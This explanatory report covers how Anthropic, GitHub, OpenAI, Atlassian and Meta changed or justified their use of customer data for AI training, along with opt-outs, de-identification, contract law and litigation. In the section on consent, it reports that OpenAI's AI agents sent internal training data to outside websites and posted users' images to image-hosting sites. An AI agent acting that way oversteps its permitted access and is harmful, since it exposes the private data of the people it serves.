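Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if that person had, in the words of its policy, "explicitly opted in". It announced the end of that rule on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. The new terms covered Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions from accounts on those plans. They did not apply to customers on commercial terms.

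Anthropic presented its policy change as "giving users the choice" to have their data improve Claude, while Open Terms Archive called it a move from an opt-in to an opt-out model. Users could already opt in under the old policy, which left anyone who expressed no preference out of training. The new policy would include those users by default.

Anthropic showed existing users the change in a pop-up window. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* described a large black "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a switch for training that was already turned on. A faint "Not now" button let people put off the decision. "Dark pattern" usually means a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make, and the term seems fair here. Users who clicked "Accept" agreed to the new terms, and also to training unless they had first noticed the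 switch and turned it off.

Existing Claude users originally had until 28 September to decide whether Anthropic could train on their chats, according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*. Anthropic's announcement now gives the deadline as 8 October. After that date, existing users had to choose before they could keep using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

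Open Terms Archive is right about the text of the policy, which lets Anthropic train on chats unless the user disables the setting. But the pop-up was a forced choice with a preset answer, which is better for users than an ordinary opt-out default. OpenAI may train on the chats of a ChatGPT user who ignores the training setting, whereas an existing Claude user who ignored the pop-up eventually lost access to Claude and so produced no new chats for Anthropic to train on. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* called this "a quiet change", which is hard to reconcile with a pop-up and an email to users, and the preset switch is a better reason to complain.

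The Decoder also argued that the design was unlawful in Europe, where a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. The argument holds only if Anthropic needed consent. Open Terms Archive recorded that Anthropic's policy instead cited a "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not depend on consent.

The same switch controls how long Anthropic keeps the data. Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and applies its existing 30-day retention period if the user refuses. Users who allow training can avoid the longer storage only by deleting conversations individually, and Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations in future training.

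The new rule covers old chats only if the user resumes them. A person who returned to a 2024 conversation to ask one more question would therefore bring that conversation under the new terms, even though Anthropic had promised, when the person wrote most of it, not to train on it without an explicit opt-in.

The arrangement has lasted. ConductAtlas found the same opt-out rule in the privacy policy that took effect on 12 January 2026.

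### GitHub's change of March 2026

GitHub's Copilot suggests code as a programmer works and answers questions about the code. According to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), GitHub used to state clearly that it did not train on data from any Copilot plan. On 25 March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opted out. The Business and Enterprise plans remained exempt.

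The new permission covers interaction data, which includes much more than the questions people type. In its announcement, GitHub listed the suggestions a programmer accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the structure of the repository and how the programmer moves through it. A repository holds a project's code, and many are private.

GitHub said that it would not train on private repositories "at rest", and that it chose those words deliberately. Copilot has to read private code to help with it, and that code becomes interaction data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) describes a matching contract clause under which GitHub may use private repository content that a user gives to an AI feature to improve its AI, subject to the opt-out.

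A freelance programmer might keep an unreleased app in a private repository and pay for Copilot Pro. GitHub promises not to train on the stored files, but this fully protects only the files that the programmer never works on with Copilot. When the programmer opens a file and asks Copilot to fix a function, GitHub may train on the request, the surrounding code and the answer. After several months of such requests, Copilot may well have processed the most valuable parts of the app.

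The owner of a private repository cannot necessarily keep its code out of training on their own. GitHub excludes repositories owned by enterprises, but for other repositories it relies on each user's own setting. If two people share a private project and only one has opted out, GitHub could apparently still train on the code that the other works on with Copilot.

GitHub honored earlier opt-outs by treating anyone who had already used a setting to stop it from collecting this data for product improvements as having opted out of training too. Everyone else had 30 days to opt out before the new default began, and could still do so later. GitHub said that people who opted out would keep all of Copilot's features.

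The licence in the new terms extends to GitHub's affiliates, including Microsoft. GitHub says that a user's opt-out still applies when the data is shared, and that it will not give the data to outside AI companies for their own training. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* noted that GitHub may, however, hire service providers to help with training. GitHub also reserved the right to extend the arrangement to more products.

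### What an opt-out does not reach

An opt-out generally takes effect only from the time the user makes it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that after an opt-out "new conversations will not be used to train our models", a commitment that does not cover older conversations. ICAI says that Claude users likewise cannot withdraw data that Anthropic has already used.

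It is less clear what happens to chats that a company has collected but not yet trained on. In the summary of its terms, GitHub says only that it stops collecting data once a user opts out. In its announcement, it also says that the program does not use interaction data "from users who opt out", which a user could reasonably read as covering older data. On Claude, the safer course is to turn the setting off and delete old conversations.

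Feedback is another exception. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including any medical details the user shared earlier. Anthropic has a similar rule and keeps feedback for five years.

Pandit and colleagues recorded Claude as the only one of the six services they studied whose contract allowed training on some data after an opt-out. OpenAI also has an exception for feedback, but it explains this on help pages, which the researchers left out because they were not part of the terms. The comparison therefore makes Anthropic look worse than OpenAI, although Anthropic was only more open in its contract.

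Anthropic may also train on conversations it has flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. Users can choose not to click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, but they can't easily avoid being flagged, because automated systems sometimes flag harmless conversations.

OpenAI makes an exception to its training opt-out for some security work. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, certain users can join "Trusted Access" programs that support more sensitive tasks. During sessions in one of these programs, Daybreak, OpenAI may use their content to improve its models even if they have turned training off. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse, and that the users' setting still applies outside those sessions.

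ChatGPT's main training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", does not cover every kind of data. Voice mode has its own control for sharing data for training, and Codex has a setting called "Include environments" that controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the user's coding environment. Signed-out users have to turn training off in each browser. The main setting affects only training. Notebookcheck points out that turning it off does not change ChatGPT's memory, connected apps or safety checks.

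A user can also opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal. Because there are two routes, some people suspected that they needed both. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that OpenAI employee Thomas Sottiaux called that suggestion "flatly false". Either route is enough for conversations, but neither changes the setting for Codex environments.

To protect a single sensitive conversation, a user can more simply open a temporary chat. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats in ChatGPT but may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary conversation under the account's usual settings. Google offers a similar option and keeps the chats for three days.

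In September 2026 some ChatGPT users said on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that the training setting had turned itself back on. The AI Downside, an anonymous blog, summarised their reports. One user had noted when they turned the setting off and later found it on. Another found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Others, notably in the EU, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company takes great care over privacy but did not explain the reports.

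These reports remain unconfirmed. A fault that occasionally resets the setting after an update or a change of plan could explain them, as could users misremembering or having more than one account. OpenAI could probably determine the cause from its own records. Users who care about the setting may want to check it after changing plans.

### How much the default decides

King and colleagues argue that defaults are "sticky", meaning that most users leave them alone, especially when they cannot see the effect, such as where their data goes. They rely on a general 2008 work on defaults by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, and did not measure what chatbot users do. The developers can count how many people opt out of training, but OpenAI's help pages and the announcements by Anthropic and GitHub give no figures.

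An example with invented numbers shows how much could depend on the default. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users who each have 20 conversations a month, for a monthly total of 200 million. If asked directly, 40% of users would agree to training and 60% would refuse. Only 10% ever look at the training setting in a menu, but half would read a pop-up before clicking through it.

If *p* is the share of users who would agree and *a* is the share who consider the choice, an opt-in gives the developer data from *p* × *a* of users, because they must both consider the choice and agree. An opt-out default gives it data from everyone except those who consider the choice and refuse, which is 1 − *a* × (1 − *p*). The second formula also applies to a pop-up preset to yes, but with a higher *a*.

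| Arrangement (hypothetical) | Share of users included | Conversations per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 4% | 8 million |
| Forced choice, no preset answer | 40% | 80 million |
| Forced choice, preset to yes | 70% | 140 million |
| Opt-out default | 94% | 188 million |
| No choice | 100% | 200 million |

The developer gets more than 23 times as much data with an opt-out default as with an opt-in default, although users want the same thing in both cases. If everyone paid attention, both formulas would give 40% and the default would make no difference.

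The result would also change if the people who opt out were unusually active. If that 6% had, on average, three times as many conversations as other users, the developer would lose about 16% of the data. That could matter for a coding tool, whose heaviest users may also be the most likely to read its terms.

Woods claims that Americans are fine with the terms they accept. A low opt-out rate would not establish this, since in the example only 6% opt out although 60% would rather not take part. Anthropic probably has better evidence than anyone, because it has used both defaults with much the same users. It could compare the share who opted in before September 2025 with the share who left the switch on afterwards. If the two were close, Woods would have a good case. A jump from a few per cent to most users would suggest that many of them left the switch on because of the pop-up's design.

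### The developers' reasons and the question of consent

The developers say that training on real conversations makes their models better. Anthropic expects it to improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning. As evidence, GitHub says that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages after it had trained on data from Microsoft employees, though it did not say in its announcement how many more. According to King and colleagues, Microsoft argues that more diverse conversations help Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references.

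Anthropic's other reason is safety. It says the data will make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. Reducing these false flags is the better argument for a broad default, because a system needs a wide range of harmless conversations to learn to recognize them. The default matters less for catching abuse, since Anthropic may use flagged conversations even from people who have opted out.

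Developers have reasons to want the data, but they could ask users for it and wait for an answer. The best argument against an opt-in is that too few people might agree, and that those who do might be unrepresentative. Microsoft comes close to making this argument in its point about diversity. The argument is serious for a company that wants its product to work in less common languages, but it would be easier to assess if developers published how many people had agreed under an opt-in. GitHub also said that its approach "aligns with established industry practices", which is true but a weak justification, because each company that adopts the default makes it more established.

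King and colleagues argue that training by default conflicts with the principle of consent. They doubt that users understand what they are allowing, particularly because people reveal more personal detail in conversation than in a search box, and it is hard to work out how one person's data affects a model. They also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. They want legislators to require an opt-in, and they would never include children's data by default.

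Pandit and colleagues also object that paying subscribers get the same default as free users and have to find the setting themselves. A company might defend training on users' data in exchange for a free service, but that defense does not cover people who pay. Business customers, who also pay, get the opposite default.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as agreeing to training. OpenAI's help page in March 2026 described what happens "when you share your content with us". The current version refers to when "you allow your content to be used to train our models", although training is still on by default. The newer wording is defensible in contract law, because users accept terms that permit training unless they opt out. But many users may never have made a decision about training.

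An accident in September 2026 showed the same ambiguity. OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. In 53 instances, the agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, wrote that the images came from people who "had not opted out" of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the same people "had agreed" to it.

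OpenAI said a filter was meant to break the link between the images and their owners, and it had most of the images taken down. It added that business customers' images would not have been in the affected training data unless an administrator had opted in. Pictures from consumers who had turned off "Improve the model for everyone" before uploading them would probably have been excluded too.

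## De-identified data and paying for the right to refuse

A supplier can promise not to train on a business customer's content and still use that content to improve its products for everyone. It usually does so through a clause about "aggregated" or "de-identified" data, meaning data pooled with other customers' data or stripped of names and other direct identifiers. The law firm Venable reports in *Contracting for AI Model Training* that it often sees terms that allow training only on such data.

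A contract can promise not to train on customer content and still let the supplier train on de-identified data, because the promise covers only content as the customer supplied it. A supplier can remove the names from customers' support tickets, train on the result, and say that it has not trained on customer content, as long as the contract doesn't count the result as customer content. The contract doesn't have to mention training. Venable warns that permission to "improve", "build" or "enhance" a service can be enough.

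The software company Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. More than 300,000 customers use its products, though it isn't a frontier developer. Atlassian's DPA (2026), which took effect on 17 August, lets the company use customer data to improve its products "for Customer only". A separate clause lets it use customer data to improve those products "generally" once it has de-identified and aggregated the data in line with the products' settings.

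In its October 2025 AI terms, Atlassian (2025) promised not to use what customers typed into its AI features, or the answers they received, to train or improve those features "across customers". It now extracts common phrases from both for that purpose.

### Metadata, pseudonymised, anonymous and de-identified data

Suppose a Confluence page says that Priya Shah wants to cut a project's budget. Metadata is information about the page, such as its length, author and time of last edit. It can still be personal data, since it may include Shah's name.

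If the company replaces "Priya Shah" with a code and keeps the list of codes somewhere else, it has pseudonymised the page. Under the GDPR, the page is still personal data for anyone who can access the list. It becomes anonymous, and falls outside the GDPR, only if nobody could identify Shah by means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A code would not make the page anonymous if colleagues know only one person runs the project.

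"De-identified" is mainly an American term. California's privacy statute uses it for information that can't reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or used to infer anything about them. To meet the definition, the business that holds the information must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, commit publicly not to re-identify it, and bind recipients to the same rules by contract. Under the GDPR, such promises don't by themselves make identifiable data anonymous.

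Atlassian defines de-identified data strictly, as data that nobody can reasonably use to single out an individual, infer information about them or link the data to them. For Americans' data, the DPA also repeats California's conditions. But when Atlassian describes its practice, it mostly mentions removing names and email addresses, along with unspecified controls against re-identification. Removing those details may not be enough to meet the definition, because a job title or an unusual event can also identify someone.

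In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on how it had treated them. It sent some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and Deloitte did not have the key. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces privacy law in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share the comments with Deloitte.

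The court held that the comments were personal data because they expressed their authors' opinions. It also held that pseudonymised data may be anonymous, and so not personal data, in the hands of a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But the SRB could identify the authors, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

This ruling helps a company that receives coded data from someone else, but it helps Atlassian much less because Atlassian also stores the original pages with the names in them. Atlassian could in principle match a stripped page to its original, so a European regulator would probably treat the stripped page as personal data while both exist. The customer is in a similar position to the SRB and cannot rely on de-identification to avoid telling its staff and clients where their data goes. The customer agreement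 that Atlassian (2026) has applied since October requires the customer to make all the disclosures and obtain all the consents needed for Atlassian's uses.

### What Atlassian uses and who can refuse

Atlassian divides the data it uses into in-app data and metadata. In-app data is what people write, such as page text, task descriptions and comments. Atlassian uses "metadata" to mean "content attributes" and "common patterns", which include more than most people would expect.

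Content attributes are numbers and labels that Atlassian derives from in-app data or that users enter in its standard fields. Examples in Atlassian's *What types of data does my organization contribute?* include a page's readability score, the similarity between two pages, the label "sales work item" and the end date of a sprint (a short period of planned work). Atlassian says the attributes it uses for all customers do not reveal health, location, workforce or financial data.

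Common patterns are words, phrases and topics, such as "vacation policy", that recur across many customers. Atlassian extracts them from searches, custom settings and conversations with its AI assistant, Rovo. It leaves out rare phrases because they might be unique to one customer.

An organisation's defaults depend on the highest plan it has for any Atlassian app, including trials, according to Atlassian's *Data contribution settings*.

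| Highest plan | Metadata | In-app data |
|---|---|---|
| Free | On; customer cannot refuse | On; customer can refuse |
| Standard | On; customer cannot refuse | On; customer can refuse |
| Premium | On; customer cannot refuse | Off unless customer turns it on |
| Enterprise | On; customer can refuse | Off unless customer turns it on |

The Stack's headline, *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users*, is therefore only partly right. Every customer can refuse the use of in-app data, and even Enterprise customers contribute metadata until they opt out. Still, Atlassian gives businesses different rights depending on what they buy, whereas GitHub exempts its business plans from training.

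Atlassian's *Data contribution settings availability* says that organisations contribute no data if they manage their own encryption keys, use its Government or Isolated Cloud, or have arrangements to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy statute. It also excludes "certain government and financial services customers". According to Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs*, state-run schools and universities do contribute.

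At least one of these exemptions also depends on the customer's plan, because Atlassian has offered customer-managed keys only on new Enterprise sites and plans to extend them to existing sites later. The policy does not cover Data Center, the version of Atlassian's software that customers run themselves, but Atlassian will retire it in March 2029.

### What happens after an opt-out

Atlassian promises more to customers who opt out than OpenAI or Anthropic promises to consumers. It says it will remove their in-app data from its improvement datasets within 30 days and their content attributes within 90 days. It also says it will retrain any models trained on that data, though it gives no deadline.

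Common patterns are an exception. After an opt-out, Atlassian stops looking for patterns in the customer's old data, but it may keep those it has extracted for up to seven years. It has already merged them with other customers' data, so it could not pick out one customer's share. Atlassian's *Understand data contribution* adds that data residency settings, which keep a customer's data in a chosen region, do not apply to this merged data.

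Atlassian can remove a customer's other contributions only because it still knows which ones came from that customer. Until it merges those contributions, the data it calls de-identified can still be traced to a company, even if it no longer contains people's names.

A customer might struggle to enforce the retraining promise, which is in Atlassian's help pages and not in the DPA. The customer agreement guarantees that products will substantially conform to their documentation, which includes the help site, but the customer would have to argue that retraining a model is part of how a product operates. If that argument succeeded, Atlassian would have to make reasonable efforts to fix the problem. If Atlassian decided a fix was impracticable, the customer could only end the subscription and recover its unused fees.

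### The same page at a small firm and at a bank

Suppose a 40-person engineering firm on the Standard plan and a bank on the Enterprise plan each have a Confluence page called "Project Heron", about a company they might buy. The page names the buyer's negotiator, gives the buyer's maximum price as $4.2 million, and mentions that the target's finance director is seriously ill. Neither organisation has changed its settings.

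| Data | Firm on Standard | Bank on Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Title and text, after de-identification | Atlassian may use it; firm can refuse at no cost | Atlassian may not use it |
| Readability score and topic label | Atlassian may use them; firm cannot refuse | Atlassian may use them; bank can refuse at no extra cost |
| Common search phrases, such as "acquisition checklist" | Atlassian may use them; firm cannot refuse | Atlassian may use them; bank can refuse at no extra cost |
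| "Project Heron" as a search phrase | Atlassian should omit it as rare | Atlassian should omit it as rare |

The bank may contribute nothing at all if it is one of the financial customers that Atlassian excludes.

The firm's administrator can protect the text of the page for free, by turning off in-app data for the whole organisation or by excluding only the Confluence space that holds the page. Excluding individual spaces is riskier because Atlassian starts using data from a new space as soon as someone creates it, unless the organisation's general setting is off.

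Refusing metadata is much more expensive. Atlassian advertises Confluence at $5.78 per user a month for Standard and $11.16 for Premium. At those rates the firm pays about $2,770 a year, and Premium would cost it about $2,580 more. The upgrade would not let the firm refuse metadata, and it might not turn off in-app data either, because Atlassian keeps existing selections where possible when a customer changes plans.

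The firm would need the Enterprise plan, which Atlassian sells through its sales team and only above a minimum number of users (Atlassian, *What is an Enterprise plan?*). Atonement Licensing's *Atlassian Cloud Pricing 2026* puts the minimum at 801 users, and a reseller's price list, The Peak Consultancy's *Service Pricing Model* (2024), likewise has no Enterprise price for Jira below that number. The smallest Confluence Enterprise subscription cost about $118,000 a year, according to Redress Compliance's *How Confluence Cloud Pricing Is Structured*. Bergmann's *Atlassian Cloud prices are changing in October 2026* (2026) reported an 8% increase for that plan, which would bring the price to about $127,000.

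These estimates come from consultants and resellers, so the exact figure is uncertain. If they are roughly right, the firm would have to pay nearly $125,000 more a year, or about $3,100 per employee, to stop Atlassian from using readability scores and common search phrases. A firm of that size seems unlikely to pay that.

The same right costs a large company little. Atonement Licensing's list, which predates the October price rise, shows Confluence at $10.50 per user a month on Premium and $11.00 on Enterprise. A company with 1,000 users could upgrade for about $6,000 a year, or $6 per person, and would also get other features. The bank presumably chose Enterprise for those features and can refuse metadata use without paying more.

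### Whether de-identification removes the harm

The argument for de-identification is that data can't hurt people if nobody can tell who it is about. This is convincing for much of Atlassian's metadata, since it is hard to see who would be hurt if Atlassian learned that people at thousands of companies search for their vacation policy.

Free text is harder to de-identify. Atlassian would remove the negotiator's name from the Project Heron page, but the page might still say that the finance director of a particular company is seriously ill, and anyone could look up the director's name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with a number in place of each user's name. Within days, reporters at the New York Times identified one woman from her searches.

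Atlassian's practice of leaving out rare phrases would probably have protected her, because her more unusual searches revealed her identity. But Atlassian describes that filter as applying to common patterns and other recurring phrases it extracts. It does not say it removes everything rare from in-app text before using it.

Commercial secrets are a separate problem, because the $4.2 million limit is not personal data. Under Atlassian's definition, the only test is whether someone can connect the data with an individual, so the page could pass with the limit still on it. Venable notes that de-identified data can still contain confidential or valuable information, and suggests that contracts set more specific requirements for removing it. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* adds that data about how a company works can be commercially sensitive even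 without identifiers.

Atlassian can reasonably reply that it encrypts the data, does not sell it, and lets the teams that improve its products see contributed in-app data only after de-identification. The uses it describes do not require Rovo to repeat anyone's text. For example, Rovo might learn that "ML" means "machine learning" to a software company and "maximum load" to a manufacturer. Since models rarely memorise text that appears only once, a competitor is unlikely to learn the price in Project Heron from Rovo.

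These safeguards don't help a firm that has promised to use a client's information for only one purpose. Letting Atlassian use it to improve products for other customers could break that promise even if nothing leaks. The firm could also be liable to Atlassian for supplying data without the necessary rights, and the customer agreement doesn't cap that liability.

Atlassian's liability for misusing customer data is normally limited to the fees for the previous twelve months, about $2,770 for this firm, and excludes lost profits. If a failure in Atlassian's security program leads to an unauthorised disclosure, the limit is twice those fees, up to $5 million. The firm has one advantage over OpenAI's business customers, because Atlassian's agreement lets the firm ask a court to stop unauthorised use of its confidential information as well as unauthorised disclosure. It could therefore seek an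 order if Atlassian kept using its pages after an opt-out.

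## Disputes over changed terms and broken promises

Almost every standard contract for an online service has a modification clause, which lets the company change the terms without negotiating. The company can therefore remove a promise about AI training unless a court, a regulator or its customers make that hard.

### How one side can change a contract

A contract normally changes only when both sides agree. Under a modification clause, customers agree in advance to a procedure for later changes. The company posts or emails the new terms, waits for any notice period to end, and treats everyone who keeps using the service as having accepted, so a customer who objects has to stop using it. OpenAI's business agreement works this way.

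US courts generally let companies change their terms but require notice. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the phone company Talk America added an arbitration clause by posting new terms on its website. Joe Douglas used the service for four years without seeing them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that he had not accepted the new terms, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the same court refused to bind delivery drivers to new terms because Amazon had not shown that its email gave them adequate notice.

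Courts may also refuse to enforce a promise that a company could cancel at will, which lawyers call illusory. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to enforce Blockbuster's arbitration clause because the company could rewrite it at any time, even for disputes that had already arisen. This doctrine can work against users who want to enforce a promise not to train on their data, since a court that found the promise illusory would not enforce it. They would do better to argue that the company must use its modification clause in good faith and apply changes only to future events.

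European consumers have more formal protection. Under EU and UK law, a court can find a clause unfair if it lets a business alter the terms without a valid reason stated in the contract. A 2019 EU regulation required online platforms to give businesses that sell through them at least 15 days' notice of changes, and banned most retroactive ones.

A company that changes its terms may not be free to train on data it collected under the old ones. Suppose someone uploads 500 photos to a service that promises not to train on them, and the service drops the promise three years later. The new terms can cover photos uploaded from then on. To train on the first 500, the company would need the user to release it from its promise, and continued use of the service is weak evidence that the user has done so. US courts have mostly dealt with retroactive changes in arbitration cases, so it is uncertain how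 they would treat old training data. Anthropic largely avoided the problem in 2025 by applying its new training terms only to new and resumed chats.

### Meta's claim on its customers' websites

In October 2026 Meta prepared to change its Commercial Terms, which cover businesses that advertise, sell or run a page on its platforms. The new version, due to take effect on 30 October, extended to the businesses' own websites. Each customer would authorise Meta to "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" web pages associated with its products or services, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026). Meta could also create "test credentials" to log in to a site. It could use what it found to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products, as quoted in Cole's *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s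 New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (2026).

Site owners normally set the conditions for crawlers in their own terms. Meta would instead have gotten permission to crawl a company's website through a contract about the company's Facebook page.

A local newspaper with such a page would apparently have opened every article on its site to Meta, including those it never posted on Facebook. It would also have had to indemnify Meta (cover its costs) if someone else with rights in the material sued. Newspapers print a lot of material that belongs to others. Colliander (2026) reported in *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta* that the Norwegian news agency NTB does not publish directly on Facebook or Instagram, but some of its customers do, and they can post NTB's work there.

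Continued use would count as acceptance of the terms. A business that objected had to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes", according to *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), which the News/Media Alliance wrote for more than 2,000 US publishers. Meta said publishers could still block its crawlers with a robots.txt file. The Alliance replied that the terms did not commit Meta to obeying such files, and that publishers generally have to allow Meta's advertising crawler for their ads to work.

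Meta denied that it wanted news articles. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote on 16 October that the update would help it "pull accurate information about products for sale on third-party websites" for advertisements and recommendations, according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). That purpose is sensible for a shoe shop that advertises on Instagram, since Meta needs current prices and stock levels. But the clause covered any content on the site and many more uses, although Meta could have limited it to product pages.

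Meta also said the update did not change how it uses crawlers, and there is some support for this. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the advertising terms already in force let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. Existing advertisers may therefore have had less to lose than critics supposed, though businesses that ran a page but bought no advertising seem to have had much more at stake.

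### Three weeks of retreat

Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, first reported on the terms on 15 October. According to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), Meta deleted the word "train" the next day and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products".

The deletion did not clearly rule out training. Meta could still "develop" and "improve" those products, and one way to develop an advertising tool is to train a model. The law professor James Grimmelmann, whom the News/Media Alliance quotes, called the new wording "still broad enough to drive a truck through". A publisher could have argued in court that Meta gave up training by deleting the word. Meta could have answered that a model that writes advertisements is a business product.

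On 23 October Meta postponed the change to 20 November. Rijo (2026) noticed in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* that Meta's preview page for the UK still gave the old date that evening. According to Colliander, the German competition lawyer Thomas Höppner suggested that the delay might also protect Meta from temporary injunctions, because courts can refuse them if the matter does not seem urgent.

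On 28 October the Oslo District Court barred Meta's Irish subsidiary from applying the change until a final ruling on whether it is lawful, according to ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026). The media companies had gone to court that week. Skipperø's *Oslo tingrett sa nei til Meta* (2026) reports that the court thought they could lose control of their own content and ordered Meta to pay 1.2 million kroner in legal costs. In its summary of the provisional decision, the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), which coordinated the media companies' case, said the court had agreed that Meta was dominant in the relevant market and that the terms were unreasonable.

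Ten companies sued. EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) gives this figure from MBL itself, and Colliander names all ten, including the broadcasters NRK and TV 2 and the newspaper groups Schibsted and Amedia. ABC News says that 180 companies requested the injunction, but Cole describes the 180 as supporters of the case. They probably include many newspapers that the ten claimants own.

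In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a formal case on 30 October. It will first decide whether Meta holds a dominant position in a UK market and, if so, whether the terms abuse that position (CMA, 2026). The CMA chose to use the Competition Act 1998 because it has only limited powers over Meta under the newer digital markets regime, where it has not yet designated Meta as having "strategic market status". The 1998 Act also allows it to impose interim measures to prevent significant damage. The CMA has not decided whether Meta broke the law. Meta said there were "no grounds" for an investigation (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*).

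A São Paulo court went further than the one in Oslo. On 3 November it prohibited Meta from using Brazilian news organisations' articles, images and videos without their consent, and from penalising organisations that refused the new terms (Garcia, 2026, *Brazilian court bars Meta AI from using news content without publishers’ permission*). Meta faces a fine of R$1 million a day if it disobeys (Gama, 2026, *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*).

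In the United States, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked Meta to withdraw the terms, but publishers do not appear to have sued. The Association of American Publishers argued that by seeking permission Meta had implicitly admitted needing it. That argument is rhetorically effective but legally weak, because careful companies often ask for permission they believe they don't need.

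Stone had promised on 28 October, the day of the Oslo ruling, that Meta would consult industry groups before changing anything. On 5 November Meta took down the preview and announced that the new terms would not take effect on 20 November. Its existing terms remain in force, so the pause did not cancel the permission to train that Southern found in the advertising terms.

Meta announced a three-stage consultation on 18 November and expects to show news organisations and regulators a revised draft in early 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026). Meta gave no new effective date, and the announcement was still the latest known step in early December. The Norwegian publishers want the new terms to respect technical opt-outs such as robots.txt and to leave AI uses to separate, paid and voluntary agreements. They also want a guarantee that Meta will not reduce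 the reach of publishers that refuse.

### Earlier retreats

Four software companies had backed down in similar disputes, and all four said that customers had misunderstood their terms.

| Company | Disputed wording | What users feared | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, August 2023 | A broad licence over customer content, for uses including AI training | Training on private calls | Promised not to train AI models on audio, video, chat or similar content |
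| Slack, May 2024 | Systems analyse messages and files to develop AI models | Private messages in a text-generating model | Stated that it does not build generative models from customer data; kept its opt-out by email |
| Adobe, June 2024 | Access to users' content by automated and manual methods | Training an image generator on unpublished work | Promised not to train generative AI on it, except for work submitted to Adobe's stock library |
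| WeTransfer, July 2025 | A licence to use files to improve machine-learning models for content moderation | Training on files sent to clients | Removed the mention of machine learning |

Zoom first promised not to train on calls "without your consent", but the administrator of the account hosting a meeting could give that consent, and a guest who disagreed could only leave the meeting. A few days later Zoom removed the exception for consent.

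WeTransfer's correction was contractually weaker. Its revised clause still let the company use files for "developing, and improving the Service". The company said publicly that it did not train AI on customers' files, but, like Meta, it had deleted a word that alarmed people without adding a prohibition.

### Lawsuits over training and recording

These companies changed their wording without anyone having to prove what they had done with the data, but a user who sues over past training usually has to prove it.

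In January 2025 Alessandro De La Torre sued LinkedIn in a federal court in California on behalf of its paying Premium subscribers. He alleged that LinkedIn had disclosed their private messages to other companies to train AI models. He claimed that this breached LinkedIn's contract with its subscribers and violated the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages. He sought $1,000 per person under the Act.

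His evidence was circumstantial. LinkedIn had introduced a training setting in August 2024 and revised its privacy policy that September. It also stated on a help page that opting out would not affect training that had already taken place. He inferred from this that LinkedIn had been training on users' data before telling them, and that the data included private messages.

LinkedIn denied it, and De La Torre dropped the case after nine days. His lawyer said LinkedIn had shown them that it did not use private messages for training. LinkedIn could settle the question quickly because it had the records, which the public has never seen. The setting, the policy and the help page showed only that LinkedIn claimed a right to train on some data, not which data it had used. If LinkedIn had refused to show its records, De La Torre would have had to persuade a judge to let the case proceed before he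 could demand them.

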